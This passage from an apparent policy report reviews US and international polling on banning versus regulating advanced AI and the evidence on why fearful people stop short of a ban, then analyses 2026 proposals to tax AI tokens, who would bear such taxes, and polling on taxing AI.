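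If people want rules rather than bans, support for a pause should drop below half once they know that standards are the alternative. If they would truly back a pause, most should still support it, even while preferring the standards. If they haven't made up their minds, small changes in wording should change the results a lot, and many people should answer differently when asked again a few months later.

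The survey should also test whether support for a ban depends on people's belief that safety standards work. A pollster could brief respondents as the Program for Public Consultation (2025) does, giving them the best case that standards can keep advanced AI under control and the best case that they can't. If support for a ban rose sharply from 21% among people who found the second case convincing, that would suggest that much of the public's preference for standards depends on a technical question researchers haven't settled.

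## Why people who fear AI stop short of a ban

Few pollsters ask people why they reject a ban, so most explanations rest on comparisons between groups or on guesswork. Researchers have run randomised experiments, which can show cause and effect, on AI's benefits, rivalry with China and the aims of regulation, but none included a ban as an option. The evidence on distrust of government and on people's own use of AI is only correlational. Nobody seems to have tested whether people reject a ban because they think AI is inevitable or because they expect rules to work.

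### Fear and support for a ban

People who fear AI more are also more likely to want it banned. The clearest evidence comes from *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, which analyses the supplementary survey that Anthis and colleagues ran in 2023. Opinion may have changed since then.

The researchers measured support for slowing AI and support for banning it on separate scales from 1 to 7. The slowdown scale averaged support for public campaigns to slow AI development, support for government regulation that slows it, and opposition to such regulation, scored in reverse. The ban scale averaged support for banning smarter-than-human AI, data centres large enough to train it, and sentient AI. The average scores were almost the same, 4.79 for slowing and 4.71 for banning. People who scored high on one scale tended to score high on the other, with a correlation of 0.64.

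Perceived risk was the average of four more answers, on whether AI is likely to cause human extinction and whether it may harm the respondent, other Americans or future generations. The researchers used a regression to estimate how well perceived risk and trust predict support for each policy. Each coefficient is the predicted change in support, in standard deviations, when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others, including age, sex, income and politics, stay the same.

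| Predictor (2023 data) | Slowdown: simple correlation | Slowdown: regression | Ban: simple correlation | Ban: regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.46 | −0.18 | −0.38 | −0.16 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.41 | −0.14 | −0.26 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in government | −0.05 | 0.16 | −0.01 | 0.12 |

Perceived risk is by far the strongest predictor of support for slowing or banning AI. Someone who scored 1.6 points higher on the risk scale would typically score about one point higher on the ban scale. Demographics, politics and exposure to AI explained only 8% of the differences in people's support for slowing AI and 6% for banning it. Adding trust raised those figures to 28% and 20%, and adding perceived risk raised both to 46%.

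Perceived risk predicted support for bans slightly better than support for slowing AI, so there is no sign that fearful people in 2023 backed a slowdown but not a ban. Part of the difference may come from a habit of agreeing with survey statements whatever they say, which the reverse-worded item on the slowdown scale would partly cancel out. The survey also can't show that fear causes support for a ban, since people who already want one may rate the risks higher to justify it.

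Still, more than half of the variation in support for bans remains unexplained. Respondents could support both policies, so the survey doesn't show why fearful people choose a milder policy than a ban when they can pick only one.

### Distrust of government

A government would have to enforce a ban, and most Americans doubt that theirs can regulate AI well. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that two thirds think government policy probably or certainly won't ensure appropriate use. In Fox News polls, 39% of voters in 2023 and 36% in January 2026 were confident that the federal government can regulate AI properly, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

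In the 2023 regression, people who trusted government more were slightly more supportive of both slowing and banning AI, which fits the idea that distrust of government keeps others from supporting restrictions. But the simple correlations were close to zero, and the relationship appeared only after the researchers held trust in AI companies and in the technology constant. People who trust government also tend to trust AI companies, and people who trust the companies tend to oppose restrictions.

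The measure of trust was also unusual, because two of its three questions asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI. When the researchers used only the question about trust itself, the coefficient for bans fell from 0.12 to 0.08. In the seven-country survey for *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, trust in government did not predict support for regulation.

Recent changes in the two parties also count against this explanation. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats now doubt the government's ability to regulate AI more than Republicans do. In Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* (2026), more than half were confident mainly among supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement, Republican men and very conservative voters. Yet Democrats' support for a temporary ban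 over no regulation rose sharply between the AI Policy Institute's two polls. If distrust strongly discouraged people from supporting a ban, Democratic support should have fallen, unless something else turned Democrats against AI at the same time.

Warnings about government power don't seem to turn many people against regulation either. AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) reports that voters supported a formal safety review by 65% to 19%, even when told it could give officials "too much control over which AI products reach the public". The poll didn't cover a ban, though, which would give officials far more control than a review.

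### Hopes for medicine and science

In 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans about AI's effect on 13 areas of life. Medical research was the only area where more people expected a positive effect than a negative one. For the economy, 19% expected a positive effect and 38% a negative one. If people stop short of a ban because of what they would lose, they are probably thinking mainly of medical progress.

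People who expect AI to bring benefits are less likely to want more regulation, though many still do. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 83% of people who expected AI to have a very negative overall impact on the country thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive impact.

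*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) also provides some causal evidence, from a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans. The experiment randomly assigned people to read that AI helps the environment, for example by saving energy in buildings, to read that it harms the environment by using a lot of electricity, or to read nothing. Respondents then rated AI's environmental impact and their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, both on scales from −100 to 100.

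The positive message raised ratings of AI's environmental impact by 20.5 points and the negative one lowered them by 29.4, leaving the two groups about 50 points apart. They differed by only about 10 points in their support for regulation. The negative message raised support by 5.4 points, while the positive one lowered it by 4.2, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

This is decent evidence that hearing about AI's benefits makes people a little less keen to restrict it. But energy savings are a less emotional subject than cancer treatment, and a ban would threaten AI's benefits, which environmental rules mostly wouldn't. So a similar experiment on medical benefits and a research ban could show a bigger effect.

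People can hope that AI will help cure diseases and still support at least a temporary halt. The totals in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey imply that at least 47% of adults both supported an immediate pause and thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI. They may have expected the pause to be short, or thought that existing AI was good enough for medical research to keep progressing.

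### People's own use of AI

A ban could take away AI tools that people rely on every day. Heavy users are also less pessimistic about AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 29% of people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the US, compared with 54% of people who hadn't used it at all. In the spring survey, 72% of heavy users were hopeful about medical research, compared with 31% of non-users.

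Heavy users and non-users differed much less on policy. In the summer, 63% of heavy users and 71% of non-users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. That 8-point gap could be chance, since its margin of error is about 9 points. Among heavy users, 60% opposed local data centres, compared with 64% of non-users.

The 2023 regression data support the same conclusion. Their measure of exposure combined how often people encountered AI systems with how often they came across news or stories about AI. Exposure had a simple correlation of −0.21 with support for slowing AI, and only −0.12 with support for bans. It had no significant effect on support for bans even before the researchers took trust and perceived risk into account. One coefficient in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* seems to suggest that more exposure raises support for slowing AI, but this is probably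 a copying error, because the coefficient and its test statistic are identical to those for trust in government in the same column.

Worry about AI has risen along with its use, which suggests that using AI does not make people protective of it. In December 2025, 48% of voters told Fox News that they used AI at least monthly, up 6 points since June, and 63% were extremely or very worried about it, up 7 points from two years earlier. Voters under 30 were three times as likely as those over 65 to use AI monthly, and their worry had risen by 13 points. In Gallup's polling, the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

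The one contrary result is from the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, in which only 44% of voters under 35 supported a formal safety review of advanced AI, compared with 74% of those over 65. Young people use AI more, so this could mean that users want to keep it free of restrictions. But the poll had only 215 respondents under 35, all from opt-in panels. Fox News, which draws its sample at random, found that voters under 30 were more likely than older ones to want a slower pace.

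None of this evidence shows how people would react if a ban threatened to take away their chatbots. Most of the proposals in these polls wouldn't do that, because they cover only systems more powerful than today's.

### Rivalry with China

Opponents of strict AI rules, including Donald Trump and Senator Ted Cruz, argue that such rules could make the US lose its technological lead. The argument should be even stronger against a ban. If voters cared more about keeping that lead than about safety, that would largely explain why people who fear AI stop short of supporting a ban.

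Most Americans want the US to lead in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of 2,000 adults rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 out of 10 or higher, and 37% rated it 10. RAND's conclusion that the public sees AI as a contest the country must win seems too strong, because people can rate a good thing highly without giving anything up. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), which offered answers in words instead of numbers, found that 43% called US leadership extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important.

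Most people choose safety when it conflicts with leading in AI. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if it meant fewer rules. The survey also found that 79% thought it important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% held both views.

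*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a similar result from the Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in mid-December 2025. Eight in ten favoured a careful approach to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. A majority of every group wanted caution, although men, Republicans and voters over 65 were more likely than others to prefer rapid development.

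Neither question made the downside of caution look very serious. Gallup mentioned slower development but not falling behind a rival, while Fox News mentioned China only as a reason to move quickly. The polling company Change Research stated the downside more plainly in April 2026. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of the 2,702 registered voters polled preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. On those terms, more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. Voters in the Napolitan News Service poll leaned the same way on this trade-off, but by only 10 points.

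Most people accept slower progress in exchange for safety, so rivalry with China doesn't explain much about attitudes to regulation. It could still explain some of the opposition to a ban, because a person might accept a smaller lead but not want American laboratories to stop while Chinese ones continue.

In the 2023 survey, a global ban was no more popular than one that didn't mention other countries. Average support was 4.64 out of 7 for a global ban on data centres large enough to train smarter-than-human AI, and 4.66 for a ban on smarter-than-human AI itself. The two bans aren't identical, but if people mainly feared their country stopping alone, the global one should have been much more popular.

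Many Americans also don't believe the US leads China in AI. In Pew Research Center's survey, 12% thought the US was ahead, 36% thought China was ahead and 33% weren't sure. People who think the US is behind may still oppose a ban because they want it to catch up.

Party differences fit the rivalry explanation better. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to call US leadership extremely or very important, by 54% to 34%, and they were less likely to choose a temporary ban over no regulation in the AI Policy Institute's poll. But Republicans also tend to be more wary of regulating business in general. The age differences are less consistent. People over 65 care about US leadership more than twice as much as people under 30, and were keener on racing in the Fox News poll. Yet when the AI Policy Institute asked whether the government should focus on helping American companies develop AI quickly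 or on reviewing models for safety, 78% of voters over 65 chose safety review, compared with 55% of those under 35.

The only randomised evidence on rivalry dates from 2018 and concerns weapons. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an experiment in which Americans read different messages about an AI arms race with China. Most of the messages had little effect on their preferences, though one caused a 27% reduction in agreement that the US should invest more in military AI. A new experiment could describe the same ban to everyone but tell only half of them that China would continue developing AI.

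### Safety and innovation in seven countries

If rivalry or hope for new technology strongly shaped opinion, people in the leading AI countries should care more about innovation than people elsewhere do. Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg tested how people weigh safety against innovation in the conjoint experiment for *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2026. They surveyed 14,239 people in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each country studied.

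Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation. Because the aim and the other features varied at random, any difference in how often people chose safety and innovation proposals must be due to the aim.

Aiming a proposal at safety instead of innovation raised the chance that people would choose it by 12 percentage points, from about 44% to 56%. This was roughly four times the effect of who wrote the rules or whether they were international. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the US, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and weaker still in India. In China the result pointed the same way but wasn't statistically significant.

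Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may care more about growth driven by technology. This is plausible, but the US has a leading AI industry too, and Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety. With only seven countries to compare, it is hard to tell which national difference matters.

The Indian result is also less certain than the sample size suggests. The supplement describes India's safety preference, like China's, as just short of significance in the weighted analysis, though both were significant without weights. The Indian weights had a standard deviation of 2.39, which gives a design effect of about 6.7 by CBS News's formula. For simple percentages, the 2,060 Indian interviews would be only about as precise as a random sample of 310.

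Many people's preferences were probably weak. Respondents chose whichever proposal came first about 56% of the time, so the order influenced their choices nearly as much as whether a proposal aimed at safety or innovation. This doesn't bias the main result, because each aim appeared first equally often. The results were similar among the 61% who passed a demanding attention check.

The preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker among people with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs than among people with none of these advantages. The advantaged group may expect to gain more from AI, but the experiment didn't test the reason for the difference.

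Every proposal in the study was a form of regulation, and none was a ban, so the results can't show how many people would choose a ban or why others would reject one. But they do count against the idea that most people stop short of a ban because they value innovation above safety.

AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, surveyed 6,961 people in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the US for *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025). In all six countries, people wanted governments to decide when AI is safe, but wanted regulation to cover only high-risk systems. Someone with that preference could accept a ban on a dangerous product and still oppose one on AI research in general.

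### A sense that AI is inevitable

Some people may reject a ban because they think nothing can stop AI. Colson, for example, claims that voters don't see stopping it as an option. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 85% of Americans agreed that countries were already competing for the most advanced AI.

People can expect AI to arrive and still want to restrict it. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, at least 31% of adults must have expected somebody to build superhuman AI while wanting companies either never to develop it or to wait until it was proven safe. Expecting it to be built could even increase support for a ban, because there is little point in banning something nobody will build.

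Some people who fear AI may stop short of supporting a ban because they think AI is inevitable, but this explanation is still a guess. The 2023 regression included no measure of inevitability, so it can't be used to test the idea. A pollster could test it by asking people how likely a ban is to work before asking whether they support it.

### The belief that rules can do the job

People have little reason to choose a ban if they think safety standards would remove the danger with fewer drawbacks. This fits the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, in which the ban lost most of its support when guardrails were the alternative. However, the institute didn't ask voters whether they expected the guardrails to work.

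The same voters did want binding rules. In the AI Policy Institute's crosstabs, 65% preferred mandatory government review of the most advanced models before release, and 22% preferred voluntary review. Voters also preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones, by 62% to 24%.

This is hard to reconcile with the two thirds of Americans who told CBS News a month earlier that government policy wouldn't ensure appropriate use of AI. If the same proportions held in a single sample, at least a third of people would prefer guardrails to a ban while doubting that government policy would ensure appropriate use. These people may think good rules are possible but that the current government won't write them. They may also see rules as a reasonable first step and want to keep a ban as a later option.

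*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) offers some indirect evidence on what people want when they think existing rules are too weak. It uses a Bayesian network, a statistical map of how survey answers depend on one another, to study attitudes to AI rules in the European Union. People's views on whether current EU regulation was adequate were among the best predictors of their support for legal requirements on AI. This is only a correlation, and the study measured support for legal requirements rather than a ban, so it does not show whether people who lost faith in safety standards would want stricter ones or want AI development to stop.

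## How a tax on AI use would work and who would pay it

A government could make AI more expensive to use instead of banning it. Several American politicians proposed this in 2026, often in the form of a token tax. In *Position*, the Oxford researchers Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) explain how such a tax could work. They define it as a surcharge on tokens at the point of sale, and want computer scientists to help make it enforceable.

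### From tokens to a tax bill

AI companies often charge customers for the tokens that a model reads and writes, and Irwin and colleagues would set the tax as a percentage of that charge. A firm that buys 1 billion tokens a month at $10 per million pays the AI company $10,000 a month, so a 5% tax would add $500.

A government could instead charge a fixed amount per token, but the amount would have to be tiny. At $10 per million tokens, each token costs a thousandth of a cent, so a tax of a hundredth of a cent would be ten times the price. One objection listed in the newsletter The AI Daily Brief is that token prices have fallen about 200-fold a year for two years, so a fixed charge that looked modest at first would soon be far higher than the price.

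Irwin and colleagues blur this distinction when they compare their tax with one on computing operations. They say that if a company halved the computing its model needs to write 1,000 tokens, a computing tax would also halve, while a token tax would stay the same. That is true of a fixed charge per token, but the percentage tax they propose would fall whenever the company cut its prices.

Irwin and colleagues would also tax only final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. Economists often recommend such exemptions because taxing what firms buy from each other distorts how they produce things. But the paper presents the token tax as a kind of robot tax, which is supposed to stop the tax system from favouring machines over workers. An insurer that replaces claims clerks with a rented model would apparently owe nothing, while a student using a chatbot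 would pay, which is roughly the opposite of what most politicians who want to tax AI intend.

### Who would collect it

The AI company would owe the tax, but the cloud company whose computers run the model would calculate it and report it to the government, because the AI company could cheat. It could report fewer tokens than it sold, hide the tokens a model uses for reasoning that the customer never sees, or secretly run a cheaper model than the one on the bill.

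The cloud company would first compare the reported tokens with its own records. If it couldn't verify the count that way, it would apply a standard rate based on average use of that type of model. As a last resort, outside auditors would inspect how the model produced its output.

Irwin and colleagues rate the token tax as highly auditable but acknowledge that the first two checks are unsolved research problems. For now, enforcement would depend on the inspections, which they expect to be hard to write into law because of intellectual property concerns.

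A percentage tax may be simpler to administer than they suggest. If the tax is 5% of what the customer pays, officials can check invoices as they do for a sales tax. Token counts would matter more when a company charges a flat monthly fee, gives AI away or bundles it with other software.

### Models run in-house or bought abroad

A firm can avoid sellers by running an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters, on its own machines. That leaves no invoice to tax and no cloud company to report the use. Irwin and colleagues call this a core problem for their design. They suggest an international register of advanced chips and hardware that can confirm what the chips are doing, but both ideas need more research.

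When a firm buys AI services from abroad, there is an invoice. Irwin and colleagues propose taxing tokens where the user is billed, so an AI company couldn't avoid the tax by moving its data centres to a low-tax country. Countries without AI companies would also get some of the revenue.

Palmer Luckey, an American defence entrepreneur, objects in The AI Daily Brief that a token tax would fall on American companies and make foreign models more attractive. This objection is strong against a tax on American sellers alone, but weaker against a tax based on where the customer is, because a foreign seller would owe the same amount. The government would still have to collect the tax from foreign sellers, which may have no staff, property or cloud provider in the country.

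### Three taxes and who pays them

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists who would pay each kind of tax. Ramzanali directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research centre, and publicly supports Casar's bill.

| Tax | Who pays, according to Ramzanali | A practical difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Token tax | AI companies and enterprise users | In-house models leave no sale to tax |
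| Automation tax | Employers | Officials must decide whether a machine replaced a worker |
| AI company tax on revenue | AI companies and enterprise users | Companies can sell AI as part of other products |
| AI company tax on profits | Businesses, through corporate income tax | A company without profits owes nothing |

Ramzanali reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (part of SpaceX) are currently unprofitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. A token tax or a revenue tax would still raise money from them.

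The token tax and the revenue tax are also similar. If a company sells AI only by the token, a 3% tax on its token sales would equal a 3% tax on its revenue.

### Who bears the cost

Congress can decide who sends the money to the government, but not who ends up worse off. If a seller raises its prices to cover a tax, its customers bear some of the cost. Economists estimate the split from elasticities, which measure how much the quantity people buy or sell changes, in percent, when the price changes by 1%. For a small tax,

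buyers' share = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + absolute demand elasticity)

Demand elasticity is negative because people buy less when prices rise, so the formula uses its absolute value. The next table applies the formula to the $500 tax with two invented sets of elasticities.

| | Buyers have few alternatives | Buyers can easily switch |
|---|---|---|
| Supply elasticity | 4 | 1 |
| Demand elasticity (absolute) | 1 | 4 |
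| Buyers' share | 4 ÷ 5 = 80% | 1 ÷ 5 = 20% |
| Buyer bears | $400 | $100 |
| Seller bears | $100 | $400 |
| Rise in the price buyers pay | 4% | 1% |
| Fall in use | about 4% | about 4% |

AI use falls by 4% in both cases, even though different people bear the cost. In the first, the price rises by 4%, and each 1% increase reduces purchases by 1%. In the second, the price rises by only 1%, but buyers are four times as sensitive to price.

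If AI companies compete hard and can add computing power at a steady cost, supply is elastic and buyers will bear most of the tax. If many buyers can switch to untaxed in-house models, sellers will bear more of it, but the government will also collect less. It isn't clear which case is closer to reality, and Irwin and colleagues call for research on the question.

A business that buys AI can pass its share of the tax on to its customers. So when a politician promises that only large companies will pay, those companies may be the only ones billed, but other people could still bear some of the cost.

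### The proposals of 2026

Casar introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act on 6 August with two other Democrats, and it went to two House committees, according to the official record, U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary from a bill-tracking service, lists one more cosponsor and no votes. The bill is separate from Casar's later bill with Sanders on superintelligence. It will expire in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless it becomes law first.

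Large AI companies would owe the greater of 2% of the market value of the tokens their models process or 3% of their revenue from AI services. Those rates would rise if unemployment, including people who have given up looking for work, went above 5%. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), the revenue would pay for jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care.

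Casar told the New York Times that the bill uses two measures to stop companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token, in an interview reproduced in MATR's *The bill to tax A.I. tokens* (2026). But at the starting rates, the token measure produces the higher tax only if a company's tokens are worth more than one and a half times its AI revenue, which could happen if it gave a lot of AI away. A company that sells its tokens at market price would owe 3% of its AI revenue, so the bill would mostly work as a revenue tax on AI companies. The tax on the firm's $10,000 monthly purchase would be $300.

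The bill treats open-weight models differently. A company that deploys one would owe the tax itself if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. For these companies, the token tax would resemble an automation tax, and officials would have to determine why each company had installed the model.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models, which the government would redistribute. He called it a "reasonable solution to the problem" even though it was against his economic interest (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). He was less specific in a more recent essay, published in June, which proposed mechanisms such as a universal basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers. Taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for it (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*).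 Anthropic's policy framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calls for new sources of tax revenue if AI causes unprecedented unemployment, so the company isn't asking for a token tax now.

Tom Steyer, a billionaire who ran for governor of California, promised to ask voters to approve a token tax on corporate AI use. His campaign's *Tom Steyer Unveils “A Jobs Guarantee for the AI Era” Plan* puts the tax at "a fraction of a cent" on each unit of data that a large AI company handles, with the money going to a state investment fund. The campaign never said what fraction, so the tax could be negligible or far above the price of the AI. Steyer conceded on 9 June, Fox News reported, so he can't put the plan to voters as governor.

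In *Why We Need to Tax AI*, Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, calls for a tax on the energy that data centres use, along with higher taxes on corporations, capital gains and wealth. She names no rate and hasn't proposed a token tax. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, describes a House bill with a similar energy tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour, which its sponsor expects to raise $1.76 billion a year.

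Most of these proposals come from Democrats, although Republican senator Josh Hawley called the push to tax AI companies "not bad", according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*.

### Replacing taxes on wages

Supporters of the tax worry that the government will lose revenue if AI replaces workers. Ramzanali points out that about three quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) cites official estimates that payroll taxes will raise $1.8 trillion in 2026 and corporate taxes $404 billion. Warren argues that the current system encourages companies to replace people, because they pay payroll tax on workers but get tax breaks for buying technology.

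A small token tax wouldn't replace much of this revenue. Suppose an insurer replaced forty claims clerks, who each earned $50,000, with AI. Payroll taxes for Social Security and Medicare take 15.3% of wages, split between employer and worker, so the government would lose $306,000 a year. If the AI used 1 billion tokens a month to do the clerks' work, a 5% token tax would raise $6,000 a year, or about 2% of the loss. Replacing all the lost revenue would take a 255% tax. Companies replace workers with AI when the AI is cheaper, so a low percentage of its price will usually raise much less than a similar percentage of the wages.

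The insurer's savings could also produce tax revenue without any new tax. If the insurer kept all of the roughly $2 million it saved each year as profit and paid the full 21% federal corporate tax, the government would get about $427,000 a year. This is more than the lost payroll tax, though the government would also lose the clerks' income tax. But many large companies pay much less than 21%. Ramzanali cites effective rates of 7.9% for Alphabet and 1.4% for Amazon.

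The revenue problem is therefore a good reason to tax the gains from AI somehow, but a weaker one for taxing tokens. Casar responds that corporate profits may have nothing to do with AI, while a tax on AI grows as companies use more of it. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, argues in his press release that the tax will raise little if AI doesn't replace millions of workers, and that if it does, the money will be there to help them. This is probably the best argument for the bill, because it means the tax would work like insurance. The tax rates would also rise with unemployment, which partly addresses the worry that 3% is too low.

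### The arguments against taxing use

In *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, Bunn and Muresiano (2026) argue that the tax code doesn't need special provisions for an AI catastrophe. Both work at the Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favours lower taxes. Their colleague Sean Bray told Bloomberg that a special tax on AI would hurt innovation and that companies would pass it on to consumers. He also called it regressive, meaning it would take a larger share of poorer people's income.

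Whether a tax on AI use would be regressive depends on who uses AI and who would pay higher prices. A tax on business software might mostly affect richer customers, but it would be harder to argue that a tax on household chatbots isn't regressive.

A token tax also can't distinguish AI that replaces people from AI that helps them, a point that Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* makes about taxes on computing. A hospital that gave its nurses an AI tool for writing up notes would owe the same tax per token as the insurer that dismissed its clerks. An automation tax would fall only on the insurer, if officials could tell which layoffs AI had caused.

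Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, told Bloomberg that nobody can easily say what counts as one token or one robot. This objection is serious for a fixed charge per token but matters less for a tax on revenue, which would require officials to define an AI service but not to count tokens.

Avoidance looks like a harder problem, especially at high rates. Few firms would buy and maintain their own computers to save $300 a month, but many might at the rates needed to replace payroll taxes. The government would then lose revenue just when AI was displacing the most workers. Leddy reports that Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution expect the tax to slow the adoption of AI while perhaps raising too little to deal with the nation's debt. They would prefer a broad reform of how the government taxes capital.

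### Whether a tax would save jobs

Casar accepts that his tax would slow the use of AI and considers this an advantage because workers would have more time to adjust. Yang, a former presidential candidate, makes the same case in *Tax the Bots*. He writes that "we generally tax things we want less of" and wants to tax AI instead of labour.

*Mitigating the Labor Displacing Effects of Automation through a Robot Tax* (Carbonara, Focacci and Santarelli, 2023) provides some experimental evidence on this. The participants were 2,000 Americans, recruited online, who had experience of running a business. Each imagined being in charge of a company with about 500 employees, 50 robots and several AI programs. They then read that the government would tax the company for its automation, reward it, or do neither, and said whether they would increase, reduce or maintain staff and automation.

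The next table converts the paper's regression results into percentages.

| Government policy, assigned at random | Would cut staff | Would cut automation |
|---|---|---|
| No tax or reward | 61% | 6% |
| Tax that raises total costs by 10% | 60% | 28% |
| Tax that raises total costs by 20% | 49% | 40% |
| Reward that lowers total costs by 20% | 73% | 5% |

Under the larger tax, the share who would cut staff was about 12 percentage points lower. The smaller tax made many people less keen on automation but had no significant effect on their staffing plans. So a tax could slow the spread of AI without saving many jobs.

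Even the smaller tax in the experiment was far larger than any tax Casar's bill would impose at its starting rates. If an AI company passed on all of a 3% tax, a business customer's total costs would rise by less than 3%, because AI is only one of its expenses. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect a tax at that rate to prevent layoffs.

The instructions probably also encouraged people to cut staff. Participants read that the business needed to "take action" to stay competitive, which may explain why 61% would reduce the staff of a healthy company even without a tax. The comparison between groups is still fair, since everyone read the same instruction. But an imaginary decision on a website is weak evidence of what an employer would do with real workers.

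### Slowing development or only use

A token tax applies when a company sells access to a finished model, so it doesn't add to the cost of training the next one. Irwin and colleagues chose this design partly to avoid discouraging investment. In Brookings' *The future of tax policy*, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood similarly argue that a tax on AI services at the point of consumption lets companies keep building advanced systems, while a tax on the underlying equipment deters investment. Warren's energy tax would be more likely to affect development directly, because data centres use electricity to train models as well as to run them.

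A token tax could still slow development indirectly by leaving AI companies with less money for research. The size of this effect depends on how the tax is split between sellers and buyers. With the invented elasticities, a 5% tax would cost the seller $100 of a $10,000 sale in one case and $400 in the other, and sales would fall by about 4% in both. Investors might then put less money into AI, but a company that expects its revenue to double in a year would hardly change its plans.

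The rates in Casar's bill would also have little effect on AI use. A 3% tax raises the price buyers pay by at most about 3%. Even if prices fell only tenfold a year, far less than the newsletter's figure, the drop would offset that increase in about five days. A tax would have to be many times higher to slow AI much, and more firms would then move to untaxed models.

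## What people say about taxing AI

In most polls, majorities support taxing AI companies, or employers who replace workers with AI, especially if the money would help workers find new jobs. But in nearly all of these polls, somebody other than the respondent would pay, so they are weak evidence about support for a tax on people who use AI. A 3% tax would hardly slow the use of AI, but voters could still reject it because many people dislike new taxes of any size.

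### Seventy-nine policies

By far the largest of these surveys comes from the Center for Shared AI Prosperity (CSAIP), which develops policies for spreading the gains from AI, and Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that tests messages for Democrats. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) reports how people responded to 79 economic policies, including taxes on AI, wage insurance and a national wealth fund.

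Respondents read a very short argument for each policy and another against it, then had to say whether they supported or opposed it, with no "not sure" option. CSAIP reports net support, which is the share in favour minus the share against. Since everyone had to choose a side, net support of +40 means 70% were in favour and 30% against, and +15 means 57.5% were in favour and 42.5% against.

After respondents saw the arguments, 61 of the 79 policies had more supporters than opponents, 48 had net support of at least +15, and a dozen had about +40 or more. Sampling error is a minor problem, because even if each respondent had rated only one policy, about 700 people would have rated each. The margin of error on the share in favour would then be about 3.7 points, before accounting for weighting.

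CSAIP found strong support for policies that move money from corporations and the richest Americans to workers, and for policies that hold AI companies responsible for disruption. A tax on AI companies fits both descriptions well. But policies on jobs and training did significantly better than policies on taxation and revenue, so people seem to like what a tax would fund more than the tax itself.

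The totals also suggest that aiming a policy at AI doesn't make it popular. Of the 48 policies that directly mentioned AI, 31 (65%) had majority support. If CSAIP counted these majorities after the arguments, as it did for the full list, then 30 of the 31 policies that didn't mention AI (97%) must have had a majority too. CSAIP included those policies as benchmarks, so they may have been more familiar. Still, about a third of the AI policies failed to win a majority after an objection only a sentence long, and opponents of a tax would say far more in a real campaign.

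### Who would pay

The closest poll question to a tax on AI use comes from YouGov, which asked people in Britain in May 2026 about a tax on work done by AI rather than humans. Overall, 47% supported it and 20% opposed it. Support was between 55% and 58% among people who had voted Labour, Liberal Democrat or Green at the last election, but Conservative voters were moderately in favour (38% to 27%) and Reform UK voters were almost evenly split (34% to 31%).

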